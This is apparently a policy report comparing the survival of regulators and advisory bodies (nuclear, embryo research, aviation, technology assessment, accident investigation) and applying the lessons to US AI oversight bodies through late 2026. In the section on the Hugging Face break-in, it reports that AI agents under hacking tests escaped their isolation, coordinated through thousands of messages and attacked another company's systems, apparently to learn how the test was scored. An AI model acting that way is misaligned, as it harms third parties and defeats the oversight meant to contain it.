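INPO also needed the NRC, as events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left the following year. Embarrassment worked only after the NRC had closed the plant and the directors were looking for someone to hold responsible.

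Chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its American members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. A disaster can therefore lead companies to form a safety body, but that body will not necessarily change how they behave.

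INPO's main critics have objected to its secrecy. Companies speak frankly to its inspectors because the public does not see the reports. A campaign group sued to obtain reports that INPO had given to the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. Outsiders therefore find it hard to judge how much INPO itself has contributed to safety. Its inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up for years despite inspections by both INPO and the NRC.

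The survival of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has never depended on an election. Its early leaders came from the nuclear navy and had similar ideas about discipline, so changes of leadership altered little. The main threat to a body like this would be members who stopped paying dues or following its guidance, and the insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave members strong reasons to do neither.

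### The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. No British law dealt with human embryos outside the body. In 1982 the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend legislation. Its 1984 report proposed a statutory authority to license clinics and research, and a ban on keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

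Parliament did not act for six years. Many of its members wanted to ban embryo research, and in 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval to a bill that would have done so, by 238 votes to 66, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and doctors could see how close Parliament had come to a ban. That year the Medical Research Council, which funds research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists created a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It inspected clinics and approved research along the lines Warnock had proposed, but it could not punish anyone who ignored it.

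In 1989 the body renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to show that it expected a law to replace it. It had given Parliament several years of evidence that licensing was workable, and researchers had used the time to campaign and explain their work. In 1990 the Commons voted by a large majority to allow embryo research under licence. The new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began issuing licences in 1991. Doctors and scientists in the field cannot chair it or make up a majority of its members, so that the profession does not appear to regulate itself.

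Two governments planned to close the HFEA. In 2004 a Labour government decided to merge it with the regulator of human tissue. A parliamentary committee that examined the draft law in 2007 advised against the merger, partly because the new body would have had too little expertise in either field, and ministers dropped the plan. In 2010 a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, which wanted fewer public bodies, proposed dividing the HFEA's work between the Care Quality Commission, England's general health inspector, and a new research regulator. The Public Bodies Act of 2011 allowed ministers to transfer the HFEA's functions without another act of Parliament.

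The HFEA's defenders included its chair, the historian Lisa Jardine, and a former chair, Ruth Deech, who sat in the House of Lords. They argued that it was valuable because it handled treatment, research and ethical judgement together. They could also point out that the savings would be small, because clinics' fees paid most of its costs. But Robert Winston, an IVF pioneer who also sat in the Lords, had long thought it bureaucratic and ineffective.

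The troubles of the Care Quality Commission, the proposed successor, helped the HFEA's defenders at least as much as these arguments did. In 2011 a television programme exposed the abuse of patients at a private hospital that the commission was supposed to be inspecting. The Commons committee that checks public spending warned in 2012 that the commission was not ready to take on the HFEA's work. Most respondents to a government consultation opposed the transfer. In January 2013 ministers decided to keep the HFEA and ordered a review of how it could save money.

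The HFEA accepted cuts in order to survive, but it kept its powers. Unlike most regulators, it oversaw a profession that had reason to fear the alternative. Working on embryos without a licence is a crime in Britain, and a scientist who has a licence can answer critics by pointing to an authority that Parliament created. This agrees with Greasley and Hanretty's finding that British bodies last longer when they make a government's promises believable.

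### The Civil Aeronautics Board

American airlines asked Congress for a regulator, and Congress created one in 1938. Several airlines were losing money, and a scandal over airmail contracts had disrupted the industry in 1934. The regulator, which became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in 1940, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Its five members had six-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for cause. Congress funded it through the annual budget.

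Economists began to attack the Civil Aeronautics Board's work in the 1960s. They found that airlines flying only within California or Texas, which the board did not control, charged around half as much as board-regulated airlines for similar distances and still made money. Between 1950 and 1974, the board also received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the main airline business, and granted none. In 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy led hearings that presented these findings as a complaint voters could understand. Presidents Ford and Carter both backed reform, as did conservatives who wanted less government and consumer groups who wanted cheaper tickets.

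The board's political insulation did not stop President Carter from appointing a chairman in 1977 who disagreed with its purpose. Alfred Kahn, an economist, believed that airlines should compete, and he used the board's broad discretion over routes and fares to approve discounts and admit more competition. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argue in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) that such actions by regulators weakened the industry's resistance to deregulation. Once the board no longer reliably protected them, airlines found a clear law less frightening than an unpredictable regulator.

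Most airlines and their unions had opposed deregulation, but United, the largest airline, supported it. Small towns feared losing their flights, so Congress promised subsidies to maintain their air service. The bill passed the House by 363 votes to 8. It removed the board's control of routes and fares in stages and closed the board at the end of 1984. The board's remaining duties passed to other agencies, mostly the Department of Transportation.

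*Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) compares the CAB with three other targets, of which only the National Endowment for the Arts survived. It argues that an active network of organisations defended the endowment. This fits the CAB, which had few defenders left by 1978. But the explanation risks being circular, since a network looks resilient once its agency has survived. Kahn's campaign also shows that the board's own leaders had stopped defending it, which an account of outside supporters can miss.

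The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucks, closed at the end of 1995. Government Executive's *Flattening Government* reports that the commission shrank from 600 employees to 302 in a year while the House and Senate disagreed over whether to abolish it. They agreed to abolish it two days before it closed.

After airline deregulation, the Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency, continued to regulate safety and certify aircraft and pilots. The experts who condemned the Civil Aeronautics Board objected to its limits on prices and competition. They had no comparable evidence that passengers would be better off without safety inspectors.

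| | AEC and NRC | INPO | HFEA | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Military control of atomic energy, then the AEC's conflicting duties | Three Mile Island | IVF and the threat of a research ban | Airline losses and a contract scandal |
| Legal basis | Statutes of 1946 and 1974 | Agreement among companies | Statute of 1990, after a voluntary body | Statute of 1938 |
| Funding | Annual budget, later mostly recovered in fees | Members' dues | Mostly clinics' fees | Annual budget |
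| Main supporters | Congress, and an industry that needs a trusted regulator | Chief executives, insurers and the NRC | Researchers, many peers and MPs | Established airlines and unions |
| Main opponents | Safety critics of the AEC, then critics of slow licensing | Critics of its secrecy | Ministers seeking fewer bodies, some doctors | Economists, consumer groups and two presidents |
| Change at the top | A commissioner dismissed and a new chairman in 2025–26 | Successors with similar aims | Several governments and chairs | A chairman who favoured deregulation |
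| Fate | AEC split; NRC survives, partly redirected | Survives | Survives, with cuts | Abolished |

### From these cases to AI

Histories tend to cover bodies that lasted or ended spectacularly, so these four can show how regulation works or fails, but not how common those mechanisms are or how often a new regulator lasts. Kahn's chairmanship shows that an ordinary appointment can defeat a regulator's insulation from politics, and Peach Bottom shows that a regulator can make an industry's self-policing effective.

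Far fewer companies train the most capable AI models than ran American nuclear plants in 1979. With five equally risky companies instead of 50, 80 per cent of each company's exposure to an accident would still come from its rivals, so they would have reason to watch one another. But American electricity companies mostly served separate territories and lost no customers by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would hesitate to let a rival's engineers inspect their work. An AI version of INPO would probably need inspectors who work for no developer, even though they might know less about the newest systems.

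AI also changes faster than reactor technology does. Even the HFEA's law became outdated within about a decade. It defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, and in 2001 a court ruled that the definition did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament hurriedly banned reproductive cloning before higher courts reversed the ruling. An AI law could become outdated in the same way much sooner, so an AI regulator probably needs the power to update its own definitions.

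Harm from AI can be harder to trace than a nuclear accident. Investigators knew within hours which plant had failed at Three Mile Island. If a criminal uses several models to plan a fraud, nobody may be able to say which developer's precautions failed, or whether better ones would have helped. Insurers then struggle to set premiums, and companies have less reason to fear a rival's carelessness. Some AI accidents will have an obvious source, and those seem most likely to lead to a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

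An AI licensing authority would have to take away software companies' existing freedom to release products without asking permission. Nuclear power began as a government monopoly, so private operators needed a licence from the start. British embryo researchers accepted a similar loss of freedom because they thought Parliament might otherwise ban their work. American AI developers who signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026 faced no comparable threat, so the accord is less likely to lead to a statute than Britain's voluntary licensing was.

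## Earlier bodies that advised on or investigated technology

A body that can only advise or investigate does not restrict companies, so proposals for one meet less resistance than proposals for a licensing authority. It may also have fewer defenders when someone wants to close it. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, counts 273 advisory committees at the US Department of Health and Human Services at the start of 2025. The department closed 75 of them (27 per cent) within the year, about seven times the average yearly closure rate for federal agencies in Lewis's data.

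The year was unusual because President Trump had ordered the government to shrink. About two-thirds of the closed committees belonged to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and most of those scored grant applications and had no oversight role. But an advisory body with a 4 per cent risk of closure each year has a 66 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and even one year like this, with a 27 per cent risk, lowers that to 51 per cent. Committees can also become less active without closing. The Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees met on 41 days in 2024 and on 15 in 2025.

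Because Lewis left advisory commissions out, histories of individual bodies have to supply most of the evidence.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to study the likely effects of new technology. Most of the government's experts worked for the president. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", and members of both parties disliked having to take the word of the president's experts.

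The founders designed OTA to be neutral. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed a director for up to six years. OTA mostly worked on requests from committees, and its reports set out options without recommending one. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and it had around 200 staff and contractors in its last years. It produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

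Complaints about OTA began early and came from both parties. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democratic senator in charge of its budget, told a hearing that colleagues kept asking him whether it duplicated other agencies' work. Many people found it slow because a full study could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before it was finished. Conservatives also came to see it as biased, especially after its critical reports on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield.

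Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the legislature's own staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, admitted that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had "done a good job" but said that other agencies could do the same work. Closing OTA saved only about 0.0015 per cent of federal spending, and *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving "largely symbolic".

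Some Republicans tried to rescue OTA's work. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions. A Senate committee report says the House adopted his amendment, but the Congressional Research Service's history says it did not pass, which may mean it never reached the final law. The Senate committee opposed the transfer because it thought a merger would harm the research service. Congress then gave OTA $3.6 million to close down.

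OTA's clients were the chairs of congressional committees, and the election had just replaced all of them. The new chairs had spent years in the minority and had requested few of OTA's studies. The House had not appointed its members of OTA's board that year. Outside Congress, people could read the reports for free, and few organisations would lose money if they stopped. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, adds that OTA's neutrality made it hard to defend, because Congress already had a larger source of neutral information. Campaigning for particular policies might have won OTA loyal allies, but it would also have confirmed the charge of bias.

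### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, introduced bills to do so in 2001, with 87 cosponsors, and in 2003, with 65. Neither got out of committee. In 2016 the House rejected an amendment to give OTA $2.5 million by 179 votes to 223. The closest attempt came in 2019, when the House passed a bill with $6 million for OTA, but the final budget left the money out.

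Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes that defeat largely to a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that studies government. The review recommended strengthening the agencies Congress already had. But members of the review panel later said they had not evaluated reopening OTA. One of them, Michael McCord, explained that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that". The long lack of support had become a reason not to consider reopening it, which shows that restoring a body can be much harder than keeping one.

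Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) began doing similar work with a $500,000 pilot study in 2002. In 2019 it opened a science and technology office with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. This required only instructions attached to GAO's budget, not a new board or statute. GAO's work also weakened the case for OTA, because opponents could point to an agency that already did the job.

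GAO was a modest replacement for most of that time, publishing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. OTA's total of 750 includes many short papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but output clearly fell a lot. Congress also turned briefly to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its requests rose from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, then fell back within four years. Congress may have wanted this kind of advice less than OTA's supporters believed, although tight budgets could also explain the fall.

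### Who stood to lose

Shockley explains the fates of four targeted agencies, including OTA, by the strength of their policy networks. Only the National Endowment for the Arts survived. It funded theatres, museums and arts councils in every state, so closing it would have hurt organisations in every senator's constituency. OTA gave contracts to some outside experts, but it mainly produced information for Congress. Researchers could have measured that difference before 1995, which partly answers the objection that a network looks strong only because its agency survived. Still, with four cases and one survivor, one cannot separate the effect of a network from the effect of handing out grants. The endowment also lost about 40 per cent of its budget, so even a strong network protected it only partially.

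The timing also mattered. As Shockley notes, the Congress that closed OTA carried out the largest contraction of federal agencies outside the immediate aftermath of a war.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. NIH, the main American funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that autumn. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions matched to each experiment's risk. NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976, with the RAC's advice.

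NIH could not forbid a recombinant DNA experiment, but an institution that broke its guidelines could lose its NIH funding. Companies without NIH funding followed the guidelines voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working.

NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience showed that most experiments were safer than many had feared. The committee moved on to gene therapy, which inserts genetic material into patients. In 1997 NIH ended the committee's role in approving individual trials but kept its public reviews of novel ones. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. Young notes that the committee gained more authority after his death. A focusing event can thus strengthen an existing advisory body as well as create a new one.

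The committee later lost that authority. It had historically reviewed in public about 20 per cent of the gene therapy trials submitted to local safety committees. NIH tightened the criteria for review in 2016, after which only 1 per cent qualified. In April 2019 NIH ended the reviews, saying that the Food and Drug Administration and local committees already did the same checks. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and gave it a broader brief to discuss new biotechnologies.

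The committee was redirected in 2019, which some accounts describe as its end, but it did not close until 2025. In May that year the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, told members that the committee would end, and the health department later gave cost as the reason. At the last meeting, on 29 September, members presented a plan they had worked on for two years for involving the public in clinical research, and Bhattacharya praised it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

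The trial reviews seem to have ended in 2019 mostly because their work was complete. The Food and Drug Administration had the legal power to stop a dangerous trial and had gained decades of experience with gene therapy. The 1 per cent figure is weak evidence that the work was complete, because NIH had written the criteria that produced it. The change also made oversight less open. The committee had discussed trials in public, whereas the Food and Drug Administration reviews most applications confidentially, and Young notes that NIH closed a national database of gene therapy studies at the same time.

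NExTRAC's 2025 closure is harder to describe as completion, because its job of looking at whatever came next had no natural end. Because the job was so open-ended, no particular group of researchers or patients depended on the committee.

RAC is some evidence that a funder can create effective oversight within two years and without a statute. Conditions on funding would work less well on frontier AI developers, which rely mostly on private money. A government could attach similar conditions to its purchases of AI, but only companies that wanted those contracts would have to comply.

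### Investigators of accidents and cyber attacks

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975. The board works out why accidents happened and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. By law, it is responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, more than a thousand a year, so no official has to decide whether a plane crash deserves an inquiry.

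Aircraft makers and airlines have reasons to cooperate with the NTSB. Supplying experts to its investigations gives them early access to the facts, and people who sue them cannot use the board's final reports as evidence. The board's caseload has protected the organisation more than fixed terms and party balance have protected its members. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, but enough members remained for the board to keep working.

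The Chemical Safety Board does similar work after explosions and leaks at chemical plants. Congress authorised it in 1990, but it began operating only in 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*. It has not had all five members since 2011, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

In the same budget request, the president proposed ending the board's funding. Safety+Health, a trade magazine, reports that this was the sixth such proposal since 2017. The administration argues that the environmental and workplace safety agencies can do the same investigations. It also objects that the board produces "unprompted studies" and recommends policies it has no authority to enforce, according to Fisher Phillips' *Chemical Safety Board Likely to Shut Down*.

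Congress rejected the first five proposals. For 2026 it kept the board's budget at about $14 million, and Trump signed the spending bill, as King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026) explains. The board has had support from both parties, and companies use its reports to prevent accidents at their plants. But that money lasted only until the end of September 2026. For the following year, a House subcommittee approved just over $8.2 million, a 41 per cent cut. The board would survive on that budget but could investigate fewer accidents.

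The board may still be at risk of closure, even though five attempts to close it have failed. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, the board would survive all five about a third of the time. The attempts were also not independent, since the same president proposed them and many of the same legislators rejected them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had much less protection. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it started work in 2022 with members from government and private companies. Its founders modelled it on the NTSB, but unlike the NTSB, it was not required to investigate particular incidents and could not demand documents. Biden asked it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies had entered federal networks, but the board studied a different security flaw first. It published three reviews in three years. In the best known, the board found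 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts, and it criticised the company's security culture.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. In a memo, the acting secretary cited the "misuse of resources". The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese-linked hackers who had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*), and the inquiry stopped.

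Lawfare notes that the administration repealed other orders on cyber security but kept the one that had created the board. A future secretary could therefore appoint new members without further authority. Four senators asked the department to restore the board in May 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), but they are not a strong constituency, and the companies the board might investigate had little reason to join them.

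### A statutory board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. It has been an independent agency under its own statute since 2007. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board needs at least three members to conduct official business.

On 27 January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) reported. One Republican seat was already empty, so Beth Williams was the only member left. The removals stopped the board from acting as a body, though Trump had not changed its statute or budget.

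The board had also lacked a quorum before 2025. After the 2007 law ended the terms of its original members, it had no working quorum until 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. It lost its quorum again in early 2017 and did not regain it until late 2018. Members had hurried to finish several classified reports before they left, according to emails in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Including the period since January 2025, the board has lacked a quorum for more than a third of its time as an independent agency, though a study that counted only abolitions would record it as surviving throughout.

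To prepare for another period without a quorum, the members adopted rules in October 2024 that let staff keep publishing reports. In April 2026, a report published under these rules supported Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and can also result in the collection of Americans' messages. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of such surveillance, said that "no one should fall for it", because the only remaining member was a former Trump appointee. A spokesperson described the report as a professional staff report, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

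The episode shows why quorum rules are hard to design. If a body needs a quorum to publish, a president can silence it by dismissing members, but without that requirement, whoever remains can publish with the credibility that a balanced board earned. A law could reduce both problems by letting career staff finish and publish investigations that a full board had begun, but not start new ones.

Companies also had a stake in the privacy board, because the European Commission relied partly on its oversight of American intelligence agencies when it agreed in 2023 to let companies send personal data to the United States. That stake did not protect members from removal, perhaps because companies could still send the data afterward.

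### Comparing the six bodies

| Body | Legal basis | Constituency | Regular workload | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute | Committee chairs | Requests from Congress | Closed for lack of funds; its law remains |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | NIH decision under a general law | NIH and gene researchers | Research rules and trials, then few trials | Redirected in 2019, closed in 2025 |
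| National Transportation Safety Board | Statute | Airlines, manufacturers and the travelling public | Every civil aviation accident | Survives |
| Chemical Safety Board | Statute | Both parties in Congress and some companies | A selection of serious chemical accidents | Funded for 2026, with closure proposed again |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Security experts and some senators | None guaranteed | Members dismissed; its order remained |
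| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Statute | Privacy groups and companies that transfer data | Mostly programmes it chose to review | One member and no quorum in April 2026 |

Being established by statute clearly helped the Chemical Safety Board, because a president who wanted to close it had to ask Congress, which refused the first five times. It protected OTA and the privacy board less, because OTA's opponents controlled Congress and the privacy board's opponent could dismiss its members.

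The NTSB may have lasted because there are accidents it must investigate. If it closed, someone else would have to investigate the next plane crash, and the public would notice if nobody did. But the NTSB also has a long record, companies cooperate with it, and no other agency obviously duplicates its work, so we can't tell from this one example which factor matters most.

Opponents of OTA, RAC's trial reviews and the Chemical Safety Board all named another agency that could do the work. Opponents of a body that investigates AI incidents could easily make the same argument, because police, cyber security officials and sector regulators already handle some of them. A law that required the body to investigate every serious incident would help answer the argument, but Congress would first have to define a serious incident. This is much harder to do for an AI model that gives thousands of people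 slightly bad advice than for a plane crash.

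## Federal AI bodies in the United States

The US government has one body whose main job is to test advanced AI models, and it has had three names since 2023. Congress funds it but has never passed a law creating it, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without a vote.

### From safety institute to CAISI

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to test them and report to the government. Days later the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. The order gave the department a lot of safety work, but the department itself decided to create an institute to do it.

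According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute began with $10 million and no power to regulate. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and it and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. Developers no longer had to report their tests, but the institute stayed open because it did not depend on the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI's new role as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The week before the change, Lutnick had said of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety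 Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, treated the change as mostly a new name for the same core mission. That was fair for the testing work, which continued, but the centre also received tasks that had little to do with safety. These include assessing foreign competitors' systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar but much more serious conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing it.

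In 2026 the centre's testing became more important to the government. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials had earlier considered 90 days. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that the order says nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, but adds that a company that refused access might still face scrutiny on national security grounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government's assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which cover risks from cyber attacks, biological agents and chemical weapons.

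### The centre in late 2026

The centre gained this role while it was losing its leaders. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

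The centre still receives $10 million a year, the same as when it started and about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, which is only a guess, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and reports that people have left.

In September Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

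A reported plan to transfer senior staff may matter more, though it is less visible. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Separately, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources were anonymous.

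Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, since the centre could gain influence within government while becoming less useful to people outside it.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. But NIST lists a paper under the centre's newest name on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, so the centre has published some guidance since the September directive. The missing reports seem to be evaluations of particular models. The centre's reports on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, date from the spring and summer.

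| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Department's decision | Department's decision |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, with a larger role under the June order |
| Purpose | Safety tests and guidance | Tests for security risks, assessing foreign systems, defending US industry abroad |
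| Head | Permanent director | Acting director since July |
| Answers to | Commerce Department | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
| Evaluations of models | Published | Apparently no longer published |

Lewis would count the institute as alive, because it has kept its location and main function through two changes of name. But the administration partly redirected it in 2025 and has partly hollowed it out since April 2026. The second judgement is less certain. A permanent director, a larger budget and a few published evaluations of American models would be enough to reverse it.

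### The Hugging Face break-in

Many people expect a serious AI incident to lead to the creation of a regulator where ordinary politics has not. The events of 2026 are the first good test of this expectation in the United States.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems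 to have been to learn how the test was scored.

Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September. At the end of the month a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters a wider investigation of AI companies. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed their voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, but leaves room for later regulation. The administration has not explained how it will check compliance. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing.

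Less than three months after the break-in, there were two investigations, an accord and a task force, but the evidence that the break-in led to all of them is mixed. The FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it cannot have been a response to that disclosure. Associated Press places Trump's policy changes after the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Other companies' models had also been involved in cyber attacks, and an election was approaching. Of these steps, only Hawley's inquiry has an obvious and direct link to Hugging Face.

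Much of the legislative work also predates the incident. Two House members published a 269-page draft law in early June, and a House committee approved a bill on CAISI later that month. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a crisis helps proposals that specialists have already written. The main change after July was that some legislators wanted to go further. Later proposals include a ban on superintelligence (AI more capable than people) and a system of federal charters for AI companies.

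By early December, less than five months after the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had not created a new statutory body in response. It is too soon to conclude that it won't, since Congress took eight months to act after Enron's bankruptcy and 22 months after Lehman's collapse. But those crises cost the public a great deal of money, while the break-in mainly hurt one company, and most people have no reason to remember it by the time Congress votes.

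### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

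The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's proper role. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement on 4 October. Under its charter, the force must also review how companies report breaches and hacks, and suggest ways to strengthen the government's response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

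That last phrase limits what the force is likely to propose. The force cannot license a model, fine a company or demand documents, and its charter does not direct it to ask Congress for a body that could. Some of its leaders have more power over AI companies through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Michael's department buys a lot of AI. If the force has any direct effect on developers, it will probably be through those agencies.

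Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge presents AI safety as a matter of national security that needs secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Their appointment has a practical advantage, since intelligence officials know more than most people about state-backed hacking. But they are not used to publishing what they find, and the government's main AI tester is already saying less publicly.

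Temporary bodies of this kind last about two years in Lewis's model, but a short life would not mean that a task force meant to write a report had failed. The report matters more to the chances of a permanent body being adopted than how long the task force lasts. If the report recommends a permanent body, Republicans in Congress could support one without opposing their president. If it finds that existing powers are enough, they will have a reason to vote against one.

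### What each bill would create

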